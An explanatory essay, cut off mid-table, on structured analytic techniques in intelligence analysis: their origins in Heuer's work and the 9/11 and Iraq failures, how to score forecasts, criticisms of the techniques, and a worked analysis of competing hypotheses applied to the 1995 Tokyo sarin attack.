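# Structured analytic techniques: how they are run, what the experiments show, and which suit testing AI safety plans

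## Why intelligence agencies adopted structured techniques

Structured analytic techniques are written, step-by-step procedures for reasoning about an uncertain question. An analyst using one might rate evidence in a matrix, list the premises of a conclusion and test them one at a time, or write a history of an imagined event. The techniques are meant to expose assumptions and reduce bias, and colleagues can check the work because it is on paper. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was teaching some of the ideas behind the techniques by the 1980s. US and allied agencies promoted them much harder after two failures: the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the mistaken judgement that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

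### Mind-sets

Much of the theory comes from Richards Heuer, who spent 24 years in the CIA's operations directorate before moving to analysis in 1975. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles he wrote for colleagues between 1978 and 1986. Their main subject is the mind-set, meaning an analyst's expectations about how a government or a type of event normally behaves. The analyst interprets each new report through these expectations.

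Heuer did not consider mind-sets a fault. Nobody can get through a day's reporting without some prior idea of what matters, and he thought a completely open mind was an unattainable ideal. *Combating Mindset*, an article in the CIA's own collection, says more bluntly that analysts are paid to have a view on whether X is likelier than Y before they open the day's reports, and that this view is usually sound. Mind-sets become a problem when the situation changes, because they are, as Heuer wrote, "quick to form but resistant to change."

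Heuer's evidence came from laboratory work on perception. In one experiment, people looked at a series of drawings that gradually changed from a man into a woman. People who see only a drawing from the middle are about equally likely to see a man or a woman, but those who had started at the man's end kept seeing a man long after a newcomer would have seen a woman. In another experiment, people who first saw a very blurred photograph needed a sharper image to recognise it than people who started with a less blurred version. Heuer thought analysts worked in much the same conditions, since they see a problem early and in fragments, and their customers want an interpretation within two or three days. He made the comparison only conditionally, and recognising a blurred photograph is very different from judging a foreign government.

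The usual official response to an intelligence failure is to collect more information. Heuer doubted that this helps as much as people suppose, and cited an experiment with eight experienced horse-racing handicappers. Each chose the items of information they found most useful, then predicted the results of 40 real races four times, using 5, 10, 20 and finally 40 items per horse. Their average accuracy stayed flat, with three getting worse, two getting better and three not changing, but all eight grew steadily more confident. The sample was very small, but the result still gives agencies that exist to acquire secrets reason to worry.

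### Confirmation bias and base rates

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes, or to give such evidence too much weight. Heuer explained it through an experiment by the psychologist P. C. Wason, who gave people the sequence 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out the rule behind it. They could propose as many sequences of their own as they liked, and Wason told them whether each one fitted. Someone who suspected "ascending even numbers" would typically try 8, 10, 14, learn that it fitted, and feel surer. However many such sequences fit, they can't prove the suspected rule, because they fit many other rules too. A better test is a sequence that the suspected rule excludes, such as 3, 5, 9. It also fits, so the suspected rule must be wrong. The real rule was any three ascending numbers. Only six of Wason's 29 subjects were right the first time they thought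 they knew the rule, and when other researchers repeated the test, none of 51 were.

Warning of a military attack poses the same problem. Many of the signs on a standard warning list fit a bluff meant to apply diplomatic pressure as well as they fit an attack. An analyst who has already settled on "attack" can find many of these signs and learn almost nothing about which of the two is under way. Heuer conceded that the analogy with Wason's puzzle is imperfect, because a single counterexample disproves a rule about numbers, while intelligence evidence usually only makes a hypothesis less likely. That limits what an analyst can achieve by trying to eliminate hypotheses, but it doesn't justify returning to collecting confirmations.

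Ignoring base rates causes a different kind of mistake. A base rate is how common something is among similar cases, setting aside the evidence about the case at hand. In Heuer's example, a fighter attacks an American reconnaissance aircraft at twilight during the Vietnam War, and the American pilot identifies it as Cambodian. In tests under such conditions, the pilot identifies aircraft correctly 80% of the time. Of the fighters in the area, 85% are Vietnamese and 15% are Cambodian. How likely is it that the attacker was Cambodian?

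Most people answer 80%. But imagine 100 such encounters. In 85 of them the fighter is Vietnamese, and the pilot wrongly reports 17 of those (20%) as Cambodian. In the other 15 it is Cambodian, and the pilot correctly reports 12 (80%). That makes 29 reports of a Cambodian fighter, of which 12 are right:

12 / (12 + 17) = 41%

So the attacker was probably Vietnamese, even though a fairly reliable witness said otherwise. Heuer argues that people ignore the base rate because it does not seem to have caused anything. When people are told instead that Vietnamese fighters carry out 85% of the harassment in the area, most use the figure and arrive at roughly 50–50, which is much closer to the correct answer. Heuer admitted to the same mistake. He habitually estimated how long a project would take from its particulars, ignored his record of overruns, and took twice as long as he had expected to write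 the book.

Heuer thought that telling analysts about these problems would not be enough. In experiments on hindsight bias, people could not correct for the bias even after psychologists explained it and urged them to. He compared such biases to optical illusions, which persist even when the viewer knows about them. Working memory is also limited, and few people can hold four explanations in their heads and compare each with twenty reports. The argument for a written procedure is that analysts can work around both limits by putting the alternatives on paper and going through them in a fixed order. This is a reasonable inference from the psychology, but the psychology does not prove that the procedure works, since people can also be biased when they fill in a matrix.

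### Puzzles and mysteries

Analysts also face two kinds of questions, which Gregory Treverton and Bryan Gabbard of RAND (2008) called puzzles and mysteries in *Assessing the Tradecraft of Intelligence Analysis*. A puzzle has an answer that somebody could find with the right information. Whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2002 was a puzzle, because the right document or a thorough inspection could have settled it. A mystery concerns a future outcome that is not yet determined, such as whether a government will fall next year, so no stolen document can resolve it.

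This distinction affects the choice of method. With a puzzle, it makes sense to list the possible answers and look for evidence that rules some out. With a mystery, the analyst can describe several ways things might go, judge how likely each is, and name the signs that one of them is beginning. A mystery can become a puzzle. In early 1998, a hijacking plot on the scale of September 11 was only one thing that al-Qaeda might some day attempt. Once its leaders agreed on the plan in late 1998 or early 1999, the plot existed and could be discovered.

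### Two failures

The chapter *Foresight—and Hindsight* in the 9/11 Commission's report (2004) identified failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management, and the report's summary ranked imagination as the most important. Yet the report also shows that some officials had considered the possibility of hijackers deliberately crashing an airliner. In August 1999, intelligence staff at the Federal Aviation Administration listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among the ways Osama bin Laden might attack. They judged it unlikely because it would give al-Qaeda no chance to bargain for the release of the imprisoned cleric Omar Abdel Rahman. The military command responsible for North American air defence considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas would crash into the Pentagon, but dropped the idea in early planning as too distracting and unrealistic.

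So people had imagined the attack, but nobody had followed the thought through. The Commission noted that since Pearl Harbor the intelligence agencies had developed methods for guarding against surprise attack. Broadly, these involve thinking about how an attack might be launched, identifying its telltale signs, collecting intelligence on those signs, and preparing defences. The Commission found no evidence that the agencies had regularly applied these methods to al-Qaeda, except in work on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It recommended finding a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination," which fairly describes what several structured techniques attempt.

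The aviation analysts' judgement depended on the assumption that hijackers want to negotiate, which a written list of premises might have exposed. But this is easy to see afterwards, and the Commission opened its chapter with a warning about hindsight. Other failures had little to do with analytic method. For instance, officials did not put two known al-Qaeda operatives on a watchlist or tell the FBI that a companion of theirs had travelled to the United States. Treverton and Gabbard thought the inquiries into September 11 were right to deal mainly with relations between the CIA and the FBI and with how the FBI worked.

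Iraq is the stronger case for changing how analysts reason. In October 2002 the intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint judgement, on Iraq's weapons programmes. The Senate's intelligence committee concluded in 2004 that most of the estimate's major judgements overstated the underlying reporting or had no support in it. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission, reached a similar verdict in 2005, finding that analysts "were too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions" (quoted in Treverton and Gabbard). This is almost exactly the mind-set problem Heuer had described, although poor collection and unreliable sources also contributed to the errors.

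Some at the CIA worried about the quality of its analysts' arguments before either failure. When Douglas MacEachin took over the agency's analytic directorate in 1993, he spent weekends reading its published papers. He estimated that about a third of those meant to help policymakers had no discernible argument behind their judgements, and another third had a flawed one. He responded with workshops and a course, "Tradecraft 2000", which nearly all the directorate's analysts and managers attended in 1996 and 1997. Jack Davis's introduction to Heuer's book records this and notes that weak papers still appeared. Many of the same analysts were working when the agencies misjudged Iraq, so this history gives little reason to expect training alone to prevent a large error.

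### What Congress required

The main legal result was the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, which the U.S. Congress passed that December. It created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee all the agencies. Section 1017 requires the director to make someone responsible for ensuring that, "as appropriate, elements of the intelligence community conduct alternative analysis" of the information and conclusions in their products. The section gives "red-team analysis" as the common name for this.

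Section 1019 requires the director to appoint a person or office to ensure that finished reports are timely, objective and free of political considerations, and that they follow proper analytic tradecraft. That person or office also reviews reports regularly. Each review should cover, among other things, whether the report separates intelligence from the analyst's assumptions, expresses uncertainty properly, and incorporates alternative analyses "where appropriate."

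The Act did not mandate structured analytic techniques, though writers on the subject commonly state that it did. Neither section names ACH (the analysis of competing hypotheses, Heuer's own technique) or any other structured procedure, and amendments up to December 2025 have not added one. Both provisions on alternative analysis leave room for discretion. For example, a dissenting paper by an outside team would satisfy the wording of section 1017.

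The common statement has some basis, because the agencies treated the techniques as a way to meet the new standards. The foreword to the Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) recommends critical thinking and structured techniques as the best way to satisfy "current and emerging mandates" from the director's office. Congress asked for alternatives and good tradecraft, and officials supplied the particular methods.

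### The primers

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the US military, published its primer in March 2008 for its own training courses. It covers fairly basic methods, such as sorting information, drawing timelines and event trees, and assessing a source separately from what the source reports. It also gives advice on framing questions, and one of its examples of a badly framed question is "Where is the WMD in Iraq?", which assumes that there is some. The DIA told analysts that using more techniques would give them more confidence in their assessments, but the handicappers Heuer described became more confident as they got more information without becoming more accurate.

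The DIA wrote its booklet as a companion to a better-known one from the CIA's training school, so some version of the CIA booklet was already in use. The standard edition of that booklet, *A Tradecraft Primer*, dates from March 2009 and sorts twelve techniques into three families. Diagnostic techniques make the evidence, assumptions and gaps behind a judgement easier to see. Contrarian techniques challenge a view analysts already hold, and imaginative techniques help analysts find possibilities nobody has considered.

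| Family | Technique | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Key assumptions check | Lists the premises a conclusion depends on and tests each one |
| Diagnostic | Quality of information check | Reviews how complete and reliable the sources are |
| Diagnostic | Indicators or signposts of change | Chooses in advance the observable events that would show a scenario beginning |
| Diagnostic | Analysis of competing hypotheses | Rates each item of evidence against every hypothesis |
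| Contrarian | Devil's advocacy | Builds the best case against a strongly held view |
| Contrarian | Team A/Team B | Sets two teams to argue for rival views |
| Contrarian | High-impact/low-probability analysis | Examines an unlikely but serious event and the paths to it |
| Contrarian | "What if?" analysis | Assumes an unexpected event has happened and explains how |
| Imaginative | Brainstorming | Gathers ideas in a group before judging them |
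| Imaginative | Outside-in thinking | Starts from broad outside forces and works in towards the issue |
| Imaginative | Red team analysis | Reasons as the adversary would |
| Imaginative | Alternative futures analysis | Builds several scenarios out of the main uncertainties |

Red team analysis has a narrower meaning here than in the 2004 Act, where the term covers alternative analysis in general. Base rates get no separate treatment, although Heuer had shown how badly people handle them. The premortem, invented by the psychologist Gary Klein, is not among the twelve techniques either. In a premortem, people assume that a plan has failed and write down why. The most similar technique in the table is "what if?" analysis.

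Other governments produced their own versions. The British Ministry of Defence issued a handbook called *Quick Wins for Busy Analysts* in 2013. Kristian Gustafson writes in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that such handbooks now "proliferate in government."

The handbooks say that the methods work but offer little proof. In the 2009 primer the CIA described ACH as "highly effective" for questions with a large amount of data, and cited no evidence. Heuer had already called it a "surprisingly effective, proven process" in the chapter of his book that sets out the technique. Earlier in the book he relied on a review of intelligence successes by Frank Stech, who found only three accounts detailed enough to show how the analysts had reasoned, all from the Second World War. In all three the analysts had tested rival hypotheses against each other. Three successes are weak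 evidence for a "proven" process without a count of the failures in which analysts did the same. When RAND later reviewed the agencies' use of structured techniques, it found that the agencies had made little effort to learn whether the techniques improved analysis.

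## What it would mean for a technique to work

Whether a structured technique works depends on what it is for, and advocates have had several purposes in mind. In *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer and Randolph Pherson (2011) list seven benefits of ACH alone. They think it reduces confirmation bias and the habit of settling on the first adequate explanation, helps analysts sort their evidence, makes disagreements less personal and leaves a record of how the analysis was done. A technique could provide several of these benefits without making analysts right more often.

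Across the techniques, advocates claim six main benefits: more accurate probabilities, better calibration, coherence, more hypotheses or failure modes found, reasoning that other people can check, and better decisions. Each needs its own measure, and a technique can do well on one and badly on another.

### Scoring probabilities

A tester can't score a judgement properly until somebody puts a number on it. Sherman Kent, one of the founders of American intelligence analysis, asked his colleagues what they had meant by a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia in a 1951 estimate. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The agencies still resisted numbers. In 2007 the National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint estimates, wrote that precise figures "would imply more rigor than we intend." A committee of scientists rejected that argument in the National Research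 Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011), partly because a vague forecast lets its author claim afterwards to have been right.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. In the version that the National Academies' *Learning from the Science of Cognition and Perception for Decision Making* (2018) describes, it runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete certainty in the wrong outcome. To calculate it, take the probability the analyst gave to each possible outcome, subtract 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it didn't, square the result, and add up the squares. Suppose an analyst says there is a 75% chance that a government will fall this year. If it falls, the score is

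(0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.125

and if it survives, the score is

(0.75 − 0)² + (0.25 − 1)² = 1.125

Many researchers count only one of the two outcomes, which halves the score and gives a scale from 0 to 1, so comparing studies requires checking which scale each one uses.

Mean absolute error is a simpler measure. It is the average distance between the stated probability and the outcome, without squaring. The two measures can rank the same forecasters differently. For example, two analysts might each forecast whether four governments will fall. The cautious analyst gives every government a 75% chance of falling, the bold one gives 90%, and three of the four fall.

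| | Cautious analyst (75%) | Bold analyst (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score for each government that falls | 0.125 | 0.02 |
| Brier score for the one that survives | 1.125 | 1.62 |
| Average Brier score | 0.375 | 0.42 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.375 | 0.30 |

Lower is better on both measures, so the cautious analyst wins on the Brier score and the bold one on mean absolute error. The Brier score squares each error, so one large mistake counts heavily. Without squaring, an analyst who thinks something is 75% likely gets the best expected score by claiming to be certain, which rewards overconfidence. Mean absolute error is a better measure when the right answer is itself a probability, as in Heuer's puzzle about the Cambodian fighter, where the correct answer is 41%. If three people answer 80%, 50% and 41%, they are off by 39, 9 and 0 points, and their mean absolute error is 16 points.

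An analyst is well calibrated if the things she calls 75% likely happen about 75% of the time. The cautious analyst managed this exactly, but four forecasts are far too few to show skill. Calibration alone is fairly easy to achieve. If one country in twenty has a coup in a typical year, an analyst who gives every country a 5% chance will be well calibrated, but her forecasts won't help a minister decide which country to worry about.

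Good calibration seems to come from feedback. The National Research Council gives meteorologists, expert bridge players and professional horse-race handicappers as examples of well-calibrated experts, and all of them get quick, repeated feedback. (The handicappers are an awkward example, given the eight in Heuer's book whose confidence exceeded their accuracy.) Intelligence analysts get much less feedback. Their forecasts may also change what happens. If a warning leads a government to deter an attack, nobody can say whether the analyst was right.

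Coherence is agreement with the rules of probability. If an analyst gives 50% to an attack, 40% to a bluff and 30% to a routine exercise, the total is 120%, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong. A tester can check this immediately, without waiting for events or knowing the answer, which makes coherence attractive to experimenters. But coherent numbers can still be badly wrong. Estimates of 98%, 1% and 1% add up to 100% even if the third possibility is the true one. Techniques that ask for long lists risk making estimates less coherent, because people tend to give the listed parts of an event more total probability than they would give the event as a whole, which psychologists call the unpacking effect. Someone else can also correct incoherent numbers afterwards with simple arithmetic (coherentization), so there is an easier alternative to a technique that only improves coherence.

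### Scoring everything else

Many of the techniques produce no probabilities. A premortem, for example, produces a list of reasons why a plan might fail, and the obvious way to score it is to count the distinct reasons. Since anyone can pad a list, it helps to have judges rate the reasons without knowing which method produced them. A better test is whether the list includes what went wrong, but this requires a real failure or a flaw planted in the plan.

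Finding more threats can also mean raising more false alarms. Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell real threats from harmless situations from how willing they are to raise the alarm. Suppose analysts review 100 situations, 10 of which are real threats. Before training, they flag 5 of the 10 real threats and 9 of the 90 harmless situations. After training, they flag 8 of the real threats and 45 of the harmless situations. They catch three more threats, but they have mostly become more willing to raise the alarm. Their d′, the standard index of the ability to tell the two apart, has dropped from about 1.3 to 0.8. The National Research Council makes the same point about investment advisers who get credit for predicting a crash from people who never counted the advisers' false predictions.

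A technique could also work in a separate sense, by letting other people check the reasoning. The 2004 Act already requires regular reviews of finished reports, which cover part of this. A harder test would be to plant a mistake in the reasoning and see whether readers who have the written record catch it more often than readers of an ordinary report. They might not, because a matrix may show that an analyst rated a report "inconsistent" with a hypothesis without showing why.

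The agencies ultimately want better decisions, which are the hardest benefit to measure. Decision analysts ask how much better somebody can choose with a piece of information than without it. By that standard, even an excellent forecast is worth nothing if it changes no decision. Asking the officials who read the reports is easier but not very reliable, since some of them may care most about whether a report supports their side in a policy dispute. Using the techniques also takes time. Heuer and Pherson claim that the techniques often save time in the long run, but add that this claim should be tested too.

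### Too much correction and too much noise

Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock set out the most serious general criticism of the techniques in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018). The intelligence agencies' own research-funding body supported the work.

Chang and his colleagues first object that most biases have an opposite, as overconfidence does in underconfidence. A technique that only pushes analysts towards doubt will help those who start out too sure and harm those who start out about right or too hesitant. Suppose an analyst is slightly overconfident, saying 80% about a class of events that happen 75% of the time. If an hour of challenging her assumptions brings her down to 60%, she has gone from 5 points too high to 15 points too low, though she will probably feel more rigorous. To know whether the hour helped, her agency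 would have to know which way she was wrong to begin with, and by how much. They complain that the agencies have no measure that would show when a correction has gone too far.

A technique meant to correct one error can cause or worsen the opposite one. Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) checked real strategic intelligence forecasts against what happened and found the analysts underconfident. If underconfidence is common elsewhere, standard warnings against overconfidence are pushing many analysts in the wrong direction. Similarly, an analyst may ignore alternative explanations at first, but after spending a day building the case for each, she may take far-fetched ones too seriously.

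The second objection is about random error, or noise, which is the scatter in judgements when different analysts look at the same evidence or the same analyst looks at it twice. Structured techniques usually break a big judgement into many small ones. With twenty reports and four hypotheses, a full matrix contains eighty ratings, and the instructions leave the analyst to decide what "consistent" means. One analyst may ask how likely the report would be if the hypothesis were true, while another asks how likely the hypothesis is given the report, which has a different answer. Chang and his colleagues suspect that breaking problems up this way makes judgements less reliable on balance, but they point out that nobody had tested this.

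Eighty small errors need not add up to a large one. If the errors are independent, many of them will cancel, and the total may be steadier than a single overall impression. But an analyst who misreads "consistent" will probably misread it in every row, and those errors don't cancel. An experimenter can measure the noise by having several analysts work on a case with the technique and several others work on the same case without it, then comparing how widely each group's answers spread. This works even when nobody knows the right answer.

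### The defenders' replies

Heuer and Pherson's main defence is that the techniques have face validity, meaning there is good reason to expect them to work. Given the limits of working memory, for example, it makes sense to break a complicated problem into smaller pieces. Some experimental evidence supports this kind of reasoning. Physicians who already knew a patient's diagnosis showed less hindsight bias when researchers first made them list reasons why each of several other diagnoses might have been correct, so a required step can help even where a warning doesn't. The National Research Council notes that this exercise resembles "what if?" analysis.

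Heuer was willing to rely heavily on face validity. In August 2010, when members of an association of intelligence teachers suggested testing ACH, he asked whether they couldn't simply trust common sense that weighing the inconsistent evidence improves analysis. He added that he would be inclined to ignore any experiment that did not exactly copy how the agencies used the technique, or how they should use it. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, say that the agencies adopted most of the techniques on similar grounds, believing that an imperfect method must be better than nothing.

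Medicine gives a good reason to doubt that belief. Threading catheters into the right side of the heart was standard practice, and it also had face validity because it gave doctors more information about very sick patients. When researchers rigorously evaluated the procedure in 1996, they found that it increased the death rate.

Heuer and Pherson also object that experiments rarely resemble analysts' work. The subjects are often not analysts and may have had little training, they work alone while real analysts work in groups, and the experimenter may change the procedure. These complaints are fair, and some apply to the trials of ACH. But if every bad result is blamed on unskilled subjects or the wrong setting, no result can count against the technique. The National Research Council accepts that a badly implemented method hasn't had a fair test, but adds that if a program "cannot be implemented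 faithfully, it has little value." A technique that fails with briefly trained users may well fail in an agency that also trains its analysts briefly.

Another reply is that critics are measuring the wrong thing. Tetlock had found that people's predictions became less accurate after they wrote scenarios, and Heuer and Pherson answer that intelligence agencies use scenarios to prepare officials for several possible futures, not to make predictions. This distinction is reasonable, but some CIA papers do make predictions. RAND's reviewers found papers that presented one scenario as the most likely and the others as less likely. Readers come away from such papers with rough probabilities, and writing the scenarios may have distorted them.

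The strongest defence of structured techniques seems to be that they leave an auditable record. Gustafson argues that critics who look for gains in accuracy misunderstand the purpose of the techniques, which is to make reasoning transparent and defensible. A commander can see what an assessment rests on, and reviewers can later learn from its mistakes. These benefits do not require the first assessment to be more accurate. But Gustafson also says that structure reduces the risk of catastrophic misjudgement, and suggests that it may explain why American and British analysts foresaw Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 when the French and Germans did not. These are claims about accuracy and need the same evidence as any others. One correct warning is weak evidence without a comparison of how the French and Germans worked.

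### RAND's review of finished reports

The closest thing to a field study is Artner, Girven and Bruce's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2017). They interviewed managers and specialists in analytic methods, held a focus group with analysts, and then checked three small sets of finished intelligence papers for explicit use of any technique.

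| Papers | Number read | Used a technique | What they used |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 | Alternative scenarios (3), assumptions check, Team A/Team B, indicators |
| National Intelligence Council products, July 2014 | 14 | 4 | A scenario exercise and a "what if?" exercise; two more papers with scenarios or indicators only in a box or appendix |
| Mixed CIA and DIA papers on four issues, 2013 | 20 | 8 | Alternative scenarios (5), brainstorming, indicators, structured historical analogies |

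That makes 18 of the 63 papers, a decade after Congress asked for alternative analysis. Some analysts may have used techniques without mentioning them, but Artner and colleagues thought this unlikely for most of the CIA papers, because nearly all of those included a note on how the analysts did their research. None of the 18 lists ACH, perhaps because all 18 dealt with mysteries and ACH is better suited to puzzles.

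The papers that used techniques covered a broader range of outcomes. Most of the others predicted a single future in which present trends continued, and did not question the assumptions behind it. The reviewers also thought that papers using techniques were somewhat better at separating assumptions from judgements and at laying out an argument. But they found some weak work among these papers, and plenty of good work that used no techniques. Many scenario papers did not explain where their scenarios came from, and some offered warning signs too general to observe.

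The finding about breadth is weaker than it sounds. A paper built on alternative scenarios necessarily contains several outcomes, so counting them mostly confirms that the paper used scenarios. The reviewers also knew which papers used techniques when they judged them. Analysts had chosen when to use a technique, and may have done so on questions that already had many plausible answers. The report is also slightly inconsistent, because the reviewers write that they saw no alternative hypotheses in the papers without techniques after noting that some of those papers briefly discussed alternative outcomes.

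Artner and colleagues did not examine accuracy. They explain that a reviewer would have to know the right answer, and that a carelessly designed accuracy study would reward analysts who pick easy questions. They suggested larger reviews, a survey and controlled experiments with groups of working analysts. Artner said in 2022 that the agencies had not paid to continue the work.

### Two verdicts on the research

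The National Research Council asked for this kind of testing in 2011. The report's final chapter, *Conclusions and Recommendations*, praises Heuer for bringing behavioural research into the agencies but observes that the agencies never systematically evaluated the techniques. The committee saw theoretical reasons to expect the techniques both to improve analysis and to interfere with it, and thought that only testing could show which effect is stronger under which conditions. It wanted every analytic product to record the method used and give numerical probabilities, so that the agencies could find out which methods were associated with accurate forecasts. It also proposed an "Analytical Olympics" in which analysts and methods would compete to give the best-calibrated probabilities.

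Stephen Coulthart reached a more favourable verdict in his 2017 article *An Evidence-Based Evaluation of 12 Core Structured Analytic Techniques*. His doctoral dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, also evaluated 12 core techniques, by reviewing a random sample of more than 2,000 studies. He found moderate to strong evidence for three of them: ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy.

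The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. The committee wanted to know how the techniques perform in the agencies' own working conditions, which almost nobody had studied. Coulthart gathered the available research and found decent support for only three of the twelve techniques. "Effective" can also mean different things in different studies, and a group can argue better yet still end up too sure of itself. Coulthart found that conflict tends to improve the quality of analysis, which counts in favour of devil's advocacy. But Artner and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate did not make people genuinely re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes left them more confident in the view they already preferred.

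Coulthart concluded that weighting the evidence appears to matter more than looking for evidence that disconfirms a hypothesis, and a very small experiment, with 21 graduate students, had a similar result. If the finding holds up, ACH may help for a different reason from the one Heuer gave, and an analyst might get much of the benefit just by asking how much each report should count.

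## How to run an analysis of competing hypotheses

An analysis of competing hypotheses starts by listing possible answers to a question and ends by ranking them. Heuer divided the work into eight steps in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book. Trainers have since turned some of his looser advice into arithmetic, and most of the technique's problems are in that arithmetic.

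The CIA's 2009 primer illustrates the technique with the nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, using four hypotheses about who was responsible. Japan's Ministry of Justice records in *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* that on 20 March 1995, five leading members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo pierced bags of sarin with umbrella tips in five train cars on three lines. But suppose an analyst has to work out who was responsible in the first days after the attack.

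### Listing hypotheses and evidence

Step 1 is to list the hypotheses. People are poor at thinking of every possibility, so Heuer wanted a group of people with different backgrounds to do this, and to judge none of the ideas until all of them were listed. In the Tokyo case, the group might settle on a religious cult, a terrorist organisation, a political movement and a criminal gang.

These four hypotheses overlap, because a cult that gasses commuters is also a terrorist organisation by most definitions. Ranking them only makes sense if at most one can be true, so the group has to define them more narrowly. It could define each by what holds the attackers together: a religious leader, a secret armed struggle, an open political campaign, or profit.

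The group must also choose how many hypotheses to keep. Heuer thought there was no correct number, but that more than seven may be unmanageable, and that greater uncertainty or higher stakes justify a longer list. He warned against dropping a hypothesis just because nothing supports it yet. Before India's nuclear tests in 1998, the US agencies reported no indication that India would test soon, but if India was hiding its preparations, analysts should not have expected to see any. Heuer was sure that ACH would have put a concealed test on the list. He was judging with hindsight, however, and the other seven steps give little help to a group that doesn't think of concealment in step 1.

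Step 2 is to list the evidence, including reports, the analyst's own assumptions, and things that are missing. For each hypothesis, the analyst asks what she would expect to see if it were true. If a cult was responsible, it needed chemists, somewhere to make the gas, and a reason to attack. Newspapers had been reporting since January on possible crimes by Aum Shinrikyo, and its founder, Shoko Asahara, ordered the attack to head off a police raid. An analyst who only asked what the attackers were demanding would have missed this unusual motive.

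The analyst also has to decide how far to trust each item of evidence. The Defense Intelligence Agency pointed out that an excellent source may pass on something he heard third-hand. It also warned about circular reporting, in which several reports seem to confirm each other but all repeat one original.

### Filling in the matrix

In step 3 the analyst draws a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. She then works across each row, judging how well that item fits each hypothesis. Heuer left the choice of notation to the analyst. A common scale runs from −2 (highly inconsistent) through 0 (neutral or not applicable) to +2 (highly consistent).

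The Tokyo matrix might look like this. The ratings are made up for illustration, as in Heuer's own example, and the last item of evidence is an assumption.

| Evidence | Religious cult | Terrorist organisation | Political movement | Criminal gang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attackers released gas in five train cars on three lines | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The gas was sarin, which takes skilled chemists to make | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
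| Sarin killed people in the provincial city of Matsumoto nine months earlier | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Newspapers have been reporting possible crimes by Aum Shinrikyo | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody has claimed the attack or made a demand | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−1** | **−2** | **−4** | **−2** |

Many of these ratings depend on assumptions. The −1 for the cult in the sarin row is based on the assumption that religious groups don't usually have chemists, but Asahara had told his followers to research sarin in 1993. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, gave British analysts a response sheet with an extra column for such assumptions. The column takes little effort to add and lets a reviewer find weak assumptions.

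Working across each row shows whether that evidence is diagnostic, meaning much more probable under one hypothesis than another. Heuer compared undiagnostic evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness is the cause. The first row of the Tokyo matrix is undiagnostic because any organised group could have sent several people into the subway.

Step 4 is to refine the matrix by deleting rows like that one and by merging, splitting or rewording hypotheses. Heuer advised keeping the deleted items in a separate list, which would help in the Tokyo case if somebody later suggested that one disgruntled chemist acted alone. The row about five train cars on three lines would then become the best evidence against that hypothesis.

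### Ranking, checking and reporting

In step 5 the analyst adds up the negative ratings in each column and ignores the positive ones. The best-ranked hypothesis is the one with the total closest to zero, so the cult hypothesis ranks first with −1.

Step 6 is to ask whether the ranking would survive a mistake in one of the important items. This ranking might not. If the analyst decides that terrorist organisations often stay silent after an attack, she changes that −1 to 0 and the terrorist organisation ties with the cult. The Matsumoto score could also be wrong. A declassified CIA report from around the time of Asahara's arrest describes the deaths there as apparently the result of a chemical leak. According to Japan's Ministry of Justice, Asahara's followers deliberately vaporised the sarin with a heated sprayer and spread it with a fan, killing eight people. A terrorist organisation has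 little reason to attack a provincial city, but it could have an accident anywhere. If the deaths came from a leak, the −1 in that row should also become 0, and both changes together put the terrorist organisation ahead.

Step 7 is to report the conclusion, including the relative likelihood of every hypothesis and the reasons for rejecting the less likely ones. Heuer pointed out that "probably true" could mean anything from 55% to 85%, so a decision-maker who relies on it has a 15% to 45% chance of acting on a mistake. The analyst can give numerical probabilities but can't take them from the matrix scores, since a score of −1 against −2 doesn't mean that the cult is twice as likely.

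Step 8 is to name indicators that would show whether the conclusion is right. On Dhami and colleagues' response sheet, analysts list indicators that would support the conclusion and, separately, those that would undermine it. For Tokyo, the supporting list might include police finding the ingredients of sarin on the cult's property. The undermining list might include a claim of responsibility from someone else, with details only the attackers could know. Writing the lists in advance makes it harder to explain away contrary evidence later.

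Heuer described the count of minuses as a rough ranking, because some evidence matters more than other evidence, and told analysts, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." An analyst who disagrees with her matrix should look for the factor she left out and add it. This protects her against a silly result, but it also lets her keep adding rows until the matrix supports her original opinion.

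### What happens to the positive ratings

The most suggestive clue in the Tokyo matrix is that newspapers were already reporting possible crimes by a particular cult. It gets a +2, but this has no effect on the result, so the cult and the terrorist organisation stay tied at −1.

The problem is easier to see with two hypotheses and five items of evidence:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Sum of negative ratings |
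|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Hypothesis B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

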